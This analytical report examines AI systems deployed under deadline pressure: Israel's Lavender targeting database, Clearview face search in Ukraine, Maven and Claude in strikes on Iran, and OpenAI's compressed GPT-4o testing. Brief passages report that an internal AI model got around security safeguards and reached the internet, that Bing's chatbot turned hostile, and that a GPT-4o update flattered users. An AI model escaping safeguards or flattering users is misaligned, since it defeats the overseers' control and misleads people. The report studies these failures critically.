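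Before the war, intelligence officers had kept a "target bank" of militants and places that analysts had researched. The air force struck much of it within days, and hundreds of officers then had to find more people to strike. Five officers told Kingsley that superiors had encouraged many officers to propose a set number of targets a day. Two people told The Washington Post that the military had also begun to require only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a name from Lavender. A third said that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but that "they sometimes cut all the work".

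Officers also had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. They often used a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with the level before the war. If phone use in a sector had fallen by half, officers would assume that half the residents of any building there had left. But phone use also falls when the power fails, and people in a war crowd into the buildings still standing. Senior American officers warned their Israeli counterparts from November 2023 that the model was producing disastrously wrong estimates. Strikes also often came hours after the last check. In one case, seven hours had passed and the intended target had left, and the bomb killed two women.

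The sources disagree about how long the loosest rules lasted. One officer told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the high limit on civilian deaths applied for most of his service, and B. remembered it falling to five and rising again. If the first officer is right, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as the army approved Lavender's lists, and the software may have played a smaller part in the deaths than Abraham's article suggests. Kingsley reports that the military halved the limit on civilian deaths for strikes on low-ranking militants from November 2023 but kept its rules far looser than before the war.

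### The military's denial, and what others confirmed

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the main claims immediately. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst proposes a target, an intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the likely harm to civilians in that case.

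Later reporting supports parts of both accounts.

| Claim in +972 Magazine | Later or separate evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people as likely militants | Three people told The Washington Post the same | Lavender is a database and makes no predictions |
| Some officers treated Lavender's lists as sufficient | Three officers told Kingsley that this happened in some units | This was never policy, and superiors would have overruled it |
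| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilian lives to kill a junior militant | Kingsley found an order that set the limit at 20 | The rules changed after 7 October but remained lawful |
| A sample showed 90 percent accuracy, and reviews took 20 seconds | These figures rest on +972 Magazine's anonymous officers | Analysts must examine each target independently |

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli commander in charge of data science described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, according to footage obtained by +972 Magazine. The commander did not name Lavender, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that the army used any such system. However, 16 soldiers and officials described Lavender to Kingsley as a database of phone numbers and addresses, much as the military does. Their description and the commander's could both be accurate if the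 database stored the similarity scores.

Checks on human targets seem to have varied widely. Some units confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than 20 seconds, but it also found cases in which soldiers did no checking. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification depended on the unit, though the military's written rules may well be as strict as it says.

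The later investigations also relied mostly on anonymous sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newsroom. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that nobody outside the IDF can fully verify the claims unless it opens its systems to inspection.

### Software from before the war

Most of this technology was older than the war. The IDF first used Habsora, or "the Gospel", which suggests buildings and other physical sites to analysts, during an operation in Gaza in 2021. Fire Factory, a related system for planning air strikes, was also first used in combat that year, according to IEMed (2025). The commander in the Tel Aviv lecture said his unit had used its people-ranking tool in the 2021 operation. The Washington Post dates Lavender's development to 2020. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts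 used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day.

The military had at least two years before October 2023 to measure Lavender's errors. The reported sample check took less than two weeks in the middle of a war, so the army could have done it in 2022, when there was time to debate who counted as a militant. After the attack, the army wanted to target tens of thousands of people rather than a few dozen senior commanders, which left too little time to study each one. One of Abraham's sources defended the use of Lavender on those grounds: "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target."

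That defence is strongest for the first days, when Israel's leaders also feared an invasion from Lebanon. It is weaker for a junior militant at home with his family two or three weeks later. Waiting another day to check his identity carried some risk, because he might have fired a rocket or joined an ambush in the meantime, but there was no fixed deadline for the check.

### Free face search for Ukraine

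Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social networks, and its customers can search them for a match. American police were already using the service when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to the Ukrainian government and offered it free. Reuters reported that, according to the company, Ukraine's defence ministry started using it on 12 March, 16 days after the invasion began. That left little time for a trial. Like Tampa's police in 2001, Ukraine paid nothing for the software, and Clearview got publicity while European regulators were pursuing it over privacy. Italy announced a fine of 20 million euros against the company that March.

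Clearview had an advantage in this war because its collection included more than two billion pictures from VKontakte, a Russian social network. The company proposed using it to identify Russian agents and the dead, reunite refugees with their families and vet people at checkpoints. According to press reports in April 2022, more than 8,600 searches had been run on dead or captured Russian soldiers. Ukrainian volunteers used some of the results to contact soldiers' families, in some cases sending photographs of the bodies. The volunteers hoped to turn Russians against the war, but critics thought the practice was cruel and likely to backfire.

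The risk from a mistaken face match depends on how the match is used. Someone identifying a body can spend an hour checking for documents or tattoos, although damage and decay make faces harder to match. After a wrong match, a mother may still be told that her living son is dead. At a checkpoint, an armed soldier has to decide in seconds, and a database of billions of faces may include someone who closely resembles a person who is not in it. Albert Fox Cahn, the head of an American anti-surveillance group, warned at the time that mismatches could get civilians killed.

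Ukraine kept the software after the first emergency passed. By November 2023, according to Time magazine, more than 1,500 officials in 18 government agencies were using it, and it had helped identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Those figures show that Ukrainian officials found the tool useful, but do not include how many identifications were wrong. With the war still going on, there was no obvious moment at which anyone would have to decide whether to give it up.

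### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The best documented wartime use of AI since then is the American military's use of the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces, helped by Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

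Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image recognition software draws a box around possible targets, and people are supposed to check its labels. The platform then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Since Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude has been available on classified military networks. Language models let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

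Claude's exact role in Iran is less certain. Free Malaysia Today's *US uses Anthropic AI, B-2 bombers and suicide drones in Iran strikes* (2026) cites one unnamed source for Claude's use in the attack and says the operational details remain unclear. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, thought it highly likely that analysts had used Claude to detect patterns and provide guidance, but inferred this from how Maven works. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, has firmer evidence on Maven's use as a whole, because senior officials said it had identified priority targets and helped choose weapons.

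Maven had much more preparation than Clearview had in Ukraine. The Pentagon founded the wider project in 2017, and the army's 18th Airborne Corps tried the platform in exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. This is impressive evidence of speed and savings in staff, but it doesn't show what share of the recommended targets were wrong. Measuring that would require checking what was really at each recommended location. The Pentagon may have run such tests in secret.

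In April 2025, before the war, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the wider effort to link American sensors and commanders, of which Maven is now a core part. It found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and limited awareness of the lessons from its own experiments. Maven was also in use before it became a "program of record", an approved programme with its own place in the budget. The deputy defence secretary ordered that change on 9 March 2026, nine days after the bombing began.

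The Pentagon and Anthropic were meanwhile arguing about what the military could use Claude for, rather than how well it worked. Anthropic's terms restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the company refused to replace them with permission for "any lawful use". The government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. StratNews Global's *U.S. Uses Anthropic AI, B-2 Bombers, Suicide Drones In Iran Strikes* reports that it did so the day before the attack and that the military used Claude anyway. President Trump had given agencies six months to switch, and a senior Pentagon official later explained that connecting another model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Removing an AI tool during a war may therefore be as hard as testing one.

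On the first day, a strike also destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it above 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, and press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In late November 2026, almost nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The strike does not prove that Maven failed, because old intelligence can mislead people without any software. But at 1,000 targets a day, staff have less time to notice that a building on an old list has become a school.

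The United States and Israel chose when to attack Iran, so surprise can't explain any haste in deploying AI there as it can in Gaza. If anyone in the Pentagon had wanted another three months of tests, the obstacle would have been a political decision.

### Do commanders reject unreliable tools?

Some people expect armies to be the last to adopt immature AI. Commanders have better reasons than city councils to insist on equipment that works, because they may lose the battle and their own soldiers if it fails. Armed forces also have long experience of testing weapons, and they train with new equipment before they fight with it.

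There is some support for this in both wars. The Israeli army reportedly used Lavender only as an aid until staff had checked a sample, and American units practised with Maven for years. Some Israeli intelligence officers were openly sceptical. Former commanders of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, worried about a "religious attitude toward AI", and an internal audit found that some programs made errors with Arabic slang. But sceptical commanders can't keep out a bad tool if their superiors want it, and according to The Washington Post, the unit's leaders removed several senior people they considered resistant to AI.

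A commander will also care most about the failures that hurt his own side. One of Abraham's sources said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior Hamas commander but not a junior militant. The army used cheap unguided bombs on junior targets, so it lost little when a name was wrong, and the family in the house suffered nearly all of the harm. The argument is therefore stronger for a drone that might crash on its own troops than for software that picks targets in somebody else's city.

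Commanders also need to find out about mistakes, and in Gaza they often did not. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, which made it almost impossible to judge the model that predicted the number. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, and so do not get them.

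Peacetime tests can't reproduce a war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern AI can fail abruptly in conditions that differ from its training, sometimes when the difference would seem trivial to a person. A system that engineers have tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, even if its training data included them. Armies therefore have a reason to try new systems in real combat, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that some governments may even seek out conflicts for that purpose. Even a commander who wants reliable equipment might favour early use, as the only realistic test available.

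## AI products launched to beat a rival's event

A competitor's event can work like a deadline for an AI company, even though the company chooses its own launch date and could wait for tests to finish, because a product released the day after the event gets less attention. In May 2024 OpenAI launched a new model one day before Google's annual developer conference, after fitting its tests for catastrophic risks into a week. Lawsuits have since blamed the rush for users' deaths. There is good evidence that the tests were short, but much less evidence that longer tests would have prevented any of the deaths.

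### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, a set of published rules on the tests and protections a model needs. OpenAI wrote the rules to prevent disasters that could kill or badly hurt many people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

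In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that these tests had taken one week. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass.

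OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a week. A member of the team responsible for them, also unnamed, said a week was enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work.

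In April, the team had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could therefore have acted on a bad result and still kept its launch date, unlike the Greek officials who tested the Athens network just before the Olympics. But the team had to warn the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the findings. An outright failure would still have been hard to miss, but a puzzling result could more easily have been approved without the second look it needed.

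It is less certain that Google's conference set the date. The Post mentions only a launch in May. The claim that OpenAI brought the launch forward comes from a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, they allege that OpenAI had planned to release the model in late 2024, until its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned what Google would present on 14 May. If that is true, the company gave up months of possible testing to launch a day before Google. Even if it isn't, OpenAI may well have picked the exact day with Google in mind.

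### What a day's lead is worth

Take again the invented system that works with probability 0.4, gains 10 if it works and costs 4 if it fails, so that launching it untested is worth 1.6. Unlike an Olympic host, a company that tests first and launches a few weeks late loses only part of the gain. If it keeps 80 percent, testing first is worth

0.4 × 8 = 3.2,

before the cost of the test, which is twice as much as launching untested. The rush pays only if coming second would destroy more than 60 percent of the gain, and few products are that sensitive to a few weeks.

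The company doesn't bear the whole loss from a failure, though. Suppose its users bear three quarters, so that the company loses 1 instead of 4. An untested launch is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 to the company, and rushing is the better choice if coming second would reduce its gain by more than 15 percent, which is much more plausible. Much of what a company gains by being first comes from its rival. Users gain very little, since Google was going to show them its new products the next day.

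### Did the short tests cause harm?

Critics of the launch often conflate three claims: that the tests were short, that they missed something, and that what they missed hurt people. OpenAI confirmed that the tests for catastrophic risks took a week. It is much harder to establish what, if anything, the tests missed.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman's new launch date "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months because it wanted to beat Google.

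This goes further than the Post's article, in which the week refers to the tests for catastrophic risks. Those tests, which check for dangers such as help with biological weapons, would not have revealed how the model treats an unhappy teenager, however long they lasted. The rush may also have shortened other tests that could have revealed this, but the Post's sources did not describe any.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that five days before the launch, OpenAI dropped its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and instructed it never to "change or quit the conversation" while also not encouraging self-harm. Such a change is defensible, because a flat refusal may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. But a company would need to test it over many long conversations, and five days is very little time for that. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025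 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

The complaint also calls Adam's death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". If OpenAI already knew what the model would do, it would have learned nothing new from longer tests, and the deadline matters much less. The Raines could win without proving that OpenAI rushed, because one of their claims is that the product was defective, and a product can be defective however long its maker tested it.

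The dates also weaken the link between the rush and Adam's death. He started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after the launch, and died in April 2025. His parents say that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm again in February 2025, and that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Google's conference can't explain a decision that OpenAI made nine months later, or why OpenAI had not found and fixed the problem by then. In court, OpenAI has denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

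Other plaintiffs have since repeated the claim about testing without adding much evidence for it. Two complaints from June 2026, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), allege that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Both quote the remark about the launch party that the Post published two years earlier. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI separately in October share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence. OpenAI's internal test results and messages from April and May 2024 would be far more useful, and courts can order the company to hand them over.

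### Two chatbots in February 2023

Google and Microsoft had gone through a similar rush a year earlier. ChatGPT's success led Google to declare a "Code Red" over the possible threat to its search engine (Fortune, 2025). On 6 February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

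An astronomer could have caught that mistake quickly, so Google seems to have rushed the advertisement at least as much as the model. The error did little harm to the public, who could not use Bard until March.

Microsoft let a limited number of people try its chatbot immediately. They soon found that in long conversations it could turn hostile or declare its love for them. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The limit was crude, but it was quick to introduce and mostly worked. The episode was also a public warning to the industry, fifteen months before GPT-4o, that a chatbot that behaves well in short exchanges may behave badly in long ones.

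### The "code red" of December 2025

By late 2025 OpenAI had fallen behind Google. On 1 December, two weeks after Google released a better model, Gemini 3, Altman sent staff a memo that declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The phrase was less dramatic than it sounds, because OpenAI had used it several times to make staff concentrate on one goal, as its research chief said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Altman also told staff to put off work on advertising and AI agents, so Google's success slowed some of OpenAI's products.

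Competition with Google may have sped up the release of GPT-5.2. Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the planned release from later in December to the 9th, though the model came out on the 11th. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI must have finished the model before Altman's memo, because business customers such as Shopify and Zoom had been trying it for several weeks. But a company can spend many months on a model and still move its release by a week or two, so Simo's account does not rule out The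 Verge's.

It is even less clear that safety suffered. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which may have had nothing to do with making it safer. The customers spent several weeks checking whether it was useful at work, which does not show how long OpenAI spent looking for harmful behaviour. Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including its answers about self-harm. It also replaced a model that was less than a month old. When a company releases models that often, a team that misses one date should not have to wait long for the next, which ought to make it easier to delay a doubtful model.

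### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models from months to days. One tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Reported testing times for four of its models appear to fall steeply, at least until GPT-5.2.

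| Model | Release | Reported testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week, for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Several weeks of trials by business customers |

The figures measure different things. During GPT-4's six months, OpenAI was also training the model to behave more safely, while GPT-4o's week covered only one kind of test. By 2025 the company had ready-made tests to run on each new model, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its work on safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

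Some safety testing is faster now. In its safety report on o3, OpenAI describes sending the model requests for harmful content and having another program grade the answers. A computer can do in hours what would take people weeks. But these tests find only the problems that someone thought to include, and they can become too easy. OpenAI had to write a harder set of harmful requests because its recent models did so well on the standard one.

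Other tests are still slow. Testers train a model further on specialist material to learn how much a determined criminal could get out of it, which takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI had also tested unfinished versions of some models instead of the ones it released. A former employee called that bad practice, while the company said the versions were almost identical. That may be true, but OpenAI could have checked by repeating some of the tests on the final models.

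In 2026 it also became clearer that testing before release can come too late. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one that it was using internally had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). No customer had that model, so a company that tested thoroughly but only just before launch would still have had the problem.

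### The case for launching early

There is a good argument for releasing products quickly. Microsoft's users discovered more about its chatbot in ten days than its staff had before the launch, or at least more than the staff had acted on. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users noticed that it had started flattering them absurdly. Companies can change a chatbot for everyone at once, and what they learn from a weak model may help them control a stronger one. It is better to discover that long conversations cause problems while the worst result is an embarrassing newspaper article.

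The argument works best when users can see that something has gone wrong and want to complain about it, as with Lucie's bad arithmetic. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be too pleased with it to complain, and a criminal who gets useful help from a model won't report it. The stakes have also risen a great deal since 2023, as models have become much better at tasks such as breaking into computer networks.

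Even when an early release makes sense, it rarely has to happen on a particular day. Microsoft would have learned the same things about its chatbot by launching in March. The company also started with a waiting list, which limited how many people could run into problems before it responded. Learning from users is a reason to release a model early to a few people, but it has little to do with what a rival is presenting that week.

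### Anthropic's six weeks

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The piece quotes Amodei's explanation in full. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

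No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

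Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not think the delay was ruinous. OpenAI had also lost time that autumn, which probably helped.

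Anthropic may have given up little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, under a plan to give them roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators could find out whether a training run had been ready to start in November.

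Amodei also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI systems from building ever better successors without human guidance. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumed there might be six more generations of Claude once such a process took off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

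The six-week pretraining delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI might speed up AI research. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the median postponement in this model is only two to three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

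The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result is close to Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because any mistake in the model would affect both.

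These forecasts estimate how much later dangerous AI would arrive, which is what matters to people who hope governments will use the extra time. Anthropic's narrower stated purpose was to secure one model's weights and improve one model's training before it began. Its engineers get the full six weeks for that work even if the rest of the field hardly slows down. Unlike an Olympic host, which cannot postpone the opening ceremony, the company can postpone the training run again if the engineers are not ready in January.

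## Which safeguards held, and why

The most useful safeguards in these cases were written limits set before the event and operators who felt free to ignore the software. Courts and regulators that stepped in afterwards often took a year or more. The table lists the main cases roughly by date. "None known" means nobody appears to have relaxed a rule for the event.

| Event and system | Rule relaxed | Evidence before use | Result | What stopped or limited it | How long that took |
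|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl and street trial, Tampa, 2001: face matching | None known | None published | No arrests | Police gave it up | Two years |
| Athens Olympics, 2004: command network | None known | Field tests 18 days before the opening | Disputed | Ordinary policing as a fallback, by one account | During the Games |
| Champions League final, Cardiff, 2017: live facial recognition | None known | Two test deployments | 93% of alerts wrong | Operators rejected bad matches; an appeal court later ruled against the police | At once; three years |
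| G20, Hamburg, 2017: face database | None known, though police wrote no set-up order | None published | Four people identified by November 2018 | Police deleted it when they had finished | At least 23 months |
| Covid-19, American hospitals, 2020: Epic's risk score | None; most such software needed no approval | Epic's own tests | Ranked patients fairly well; most ward alerts wrong | Michigan tested it before relying on it | Ten weeks |
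| Election, Clark County, 2020: signature software | None known; a law allowing electronic checks followed the first use | County's own tests, unpublished | Error rate unknown | Staff checked the 70% it did not accept | At once |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022: Clearview face search | None known | Earlier use by American police | Error rate unknown | Nothing known | Still in use in late 2023 |
| Gaza war, 2023: Lavender | Limits on civilian deaths; checks on targets | A sample of several hundred names, reportedly | At least 10% of names wrong, reportedly | Army halved the limit on civilian deaths for junior targets | About a month |
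| Google's conference, 2024: GPT-4o | None known | One week of tests for catastrophic risks | Link to deaths disputed | Lawsuits, still undecided | First suit after 15 months |
| Paris Olympics, 2024: AI video surveillance | Temporary legal exception | Laboratory tests of five products | Good on intrusions, poor on bags and fires | Bans in the law; an expiry date | From the start; 22 months |
| American election, 2024: Google's chatbot | None | Known errors | Many wrong answers in tests | Google restricted election answers, with gaps | Eleven months before the vote |
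| Paris AI summit, 2025: Lucie | None known | Low test scores | Absurd answers | Public ridicule | Two days |
| Iran war, 2026: Maven | None known | Years of exercises | Error rate unpublished | Nothing known | No end yet |
| World Cup, Kansas City, 2026: cameras on buses | None known | None on public transport | Not ready for the event | Weak routers; Missouri withheld money | Before launch |
| Midterms, 2026: SAVE citizenship checks | None known | Launched while still adding data | 22% of flagged people were citizens | Some officials objected | Error count came after polling day |

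Someone openly relaxed a rule in only two of the fifteen cases, Gaza and the Paris Olympics. In most of the others, nobody was clearly required to show that the system worked, so there were few rules to relax.

### Limits written in advance

France's ban on facial recognition was in force before the Olympics and held throughout them. It was fairly easy to check, because software either compares faces or it doesn't, and the police and transport companies that ran the cameras could not change the ban. The Israeli army also had limits before the war, but its own leaders could loosen them and did so within hours of the attack. OpenAI also had control over its own safeguards, because it set both its testing rules and its launch date.

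Outside AI, a limit on authorising Covid-19 vaccines in the United States survived much heavier pressure. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. That summer, the FDA had decided to ask for a median of two months' follow-up before authorising a vaccine for emergency use. Researchers therefore had to follow at least half of the vaccinated volunteers for two months or more after their last dose.

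Krause and Gruber (2020), two FDA vaccine officials, explained the two-month rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves doctors some time to notice and assess them. It also gives some warning if protection fades quickly. The FDA usually wants at least six months of safety data for a full licence, so the rule relaxed that standard, but there was a medical reason for the cutoff. Peter Marks, the agency's vaccine chief, said a median of seven weeks would also be fine, as Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*.

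In 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel led by Democrats, published an account of the dispute based on emails and interviews. The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September 2020. Officials there objected to the two months, and Trump called the guidance "a political move". On 6 October the FDA published the same advice in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers, without asking permission. The White House chief of staff rang later that day to say the guidance could go ahead. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December.

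The rule held partly because the FDA had told companies about it while they were designing their trials. Nine of them also promised publicly in September not to apply until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, expected companies to follow the guidance because they needed the public to see the FDA's approval as genuine. The commissioner, Stephen Hahn, warned officials that the press would report any change and that public confidence would fall further.

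The FDA had done much worse with two treatments that year. It authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, in March and withdrew the authorisation in June. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican convention, although government scientists had doubts about the data. Hahn overstated the benefit at a press conference and then apologised. He ran the agency all three times, so his character can't explain why it stood firm only once. Having a number that the companies already knew, and a reason for it, probably helped a good deal.

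Each week's delay of a working vaccine means more deaths, and Hahn recalled that Trump wanted speed for that reason. Krause and Gruber answered that the vaccine would go to millions of healthy people and that its success depended on public confidence.

An advance rule can also be too strict, and enforcing it can do harm if nobody has planned for the failure of the only approved product. Early in 2020 the FDA required laboratories to get emergency authorisation for Covid tests they had developed themselves. The government's own test kit had a faulty component, but when public laboratories asked in late February to use their own tests, the agency at first refused, according to Gibbs and Javitt in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*. Both are lawyers who worked for laboratories and test makers, so they are hardly neutral, but the faulty kit did delay testing.

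### Do sunset clauses lead to expiry?

Sunset clauses usually take effect well after the event, and research is mixed on how often lawmakers let them do so. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist* that most of the temporary Israeli laws in the study had expired, contrary to what many scholars assume. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49 percent of all legislation in Israel's first parliament to 15.41 percent in its nineteenth. But a temporary law can cover any subject, and one that nobody needs any more will lapse without opposition, whereas security powers usually have an agency that wants to keep them.

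Australia's experience is less encouraging. In 2003 its parliament let ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, compel people to answer questions and seek their detention for up to seven days. The powers would expire after three years, which the opposition leader called a "test run". Parliament then renewed them for ten years, although its own committee had recommended five, and in 2014 it extended them by another three years before the next review had taken place. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) argue in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* that the sunset clause served only to make the powers acceptable to the opposition. By then ASIO had never asked to detain anyone, and an official monitor had found no scenario, real or hypothetical, in which detention was the only way to achieve its purpose.

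Renewal debates can be perfunctory. In 2003, four members of the House of Lords spoke on whether Britain should keep detaining foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister proposing it. In 2006, only 13 MPs came to the first debate on renewing another set of counter-terrorism powers. Parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*.

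Lauenroth (2025) takes a more hopeful view in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, arguing that the need to renew Section 702, an American surveillance power, repeatedly made Congress deliberate. Lauenroth also argues that Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force, which had no expiry date, would almost certainly have narrowed over time if it had had one.

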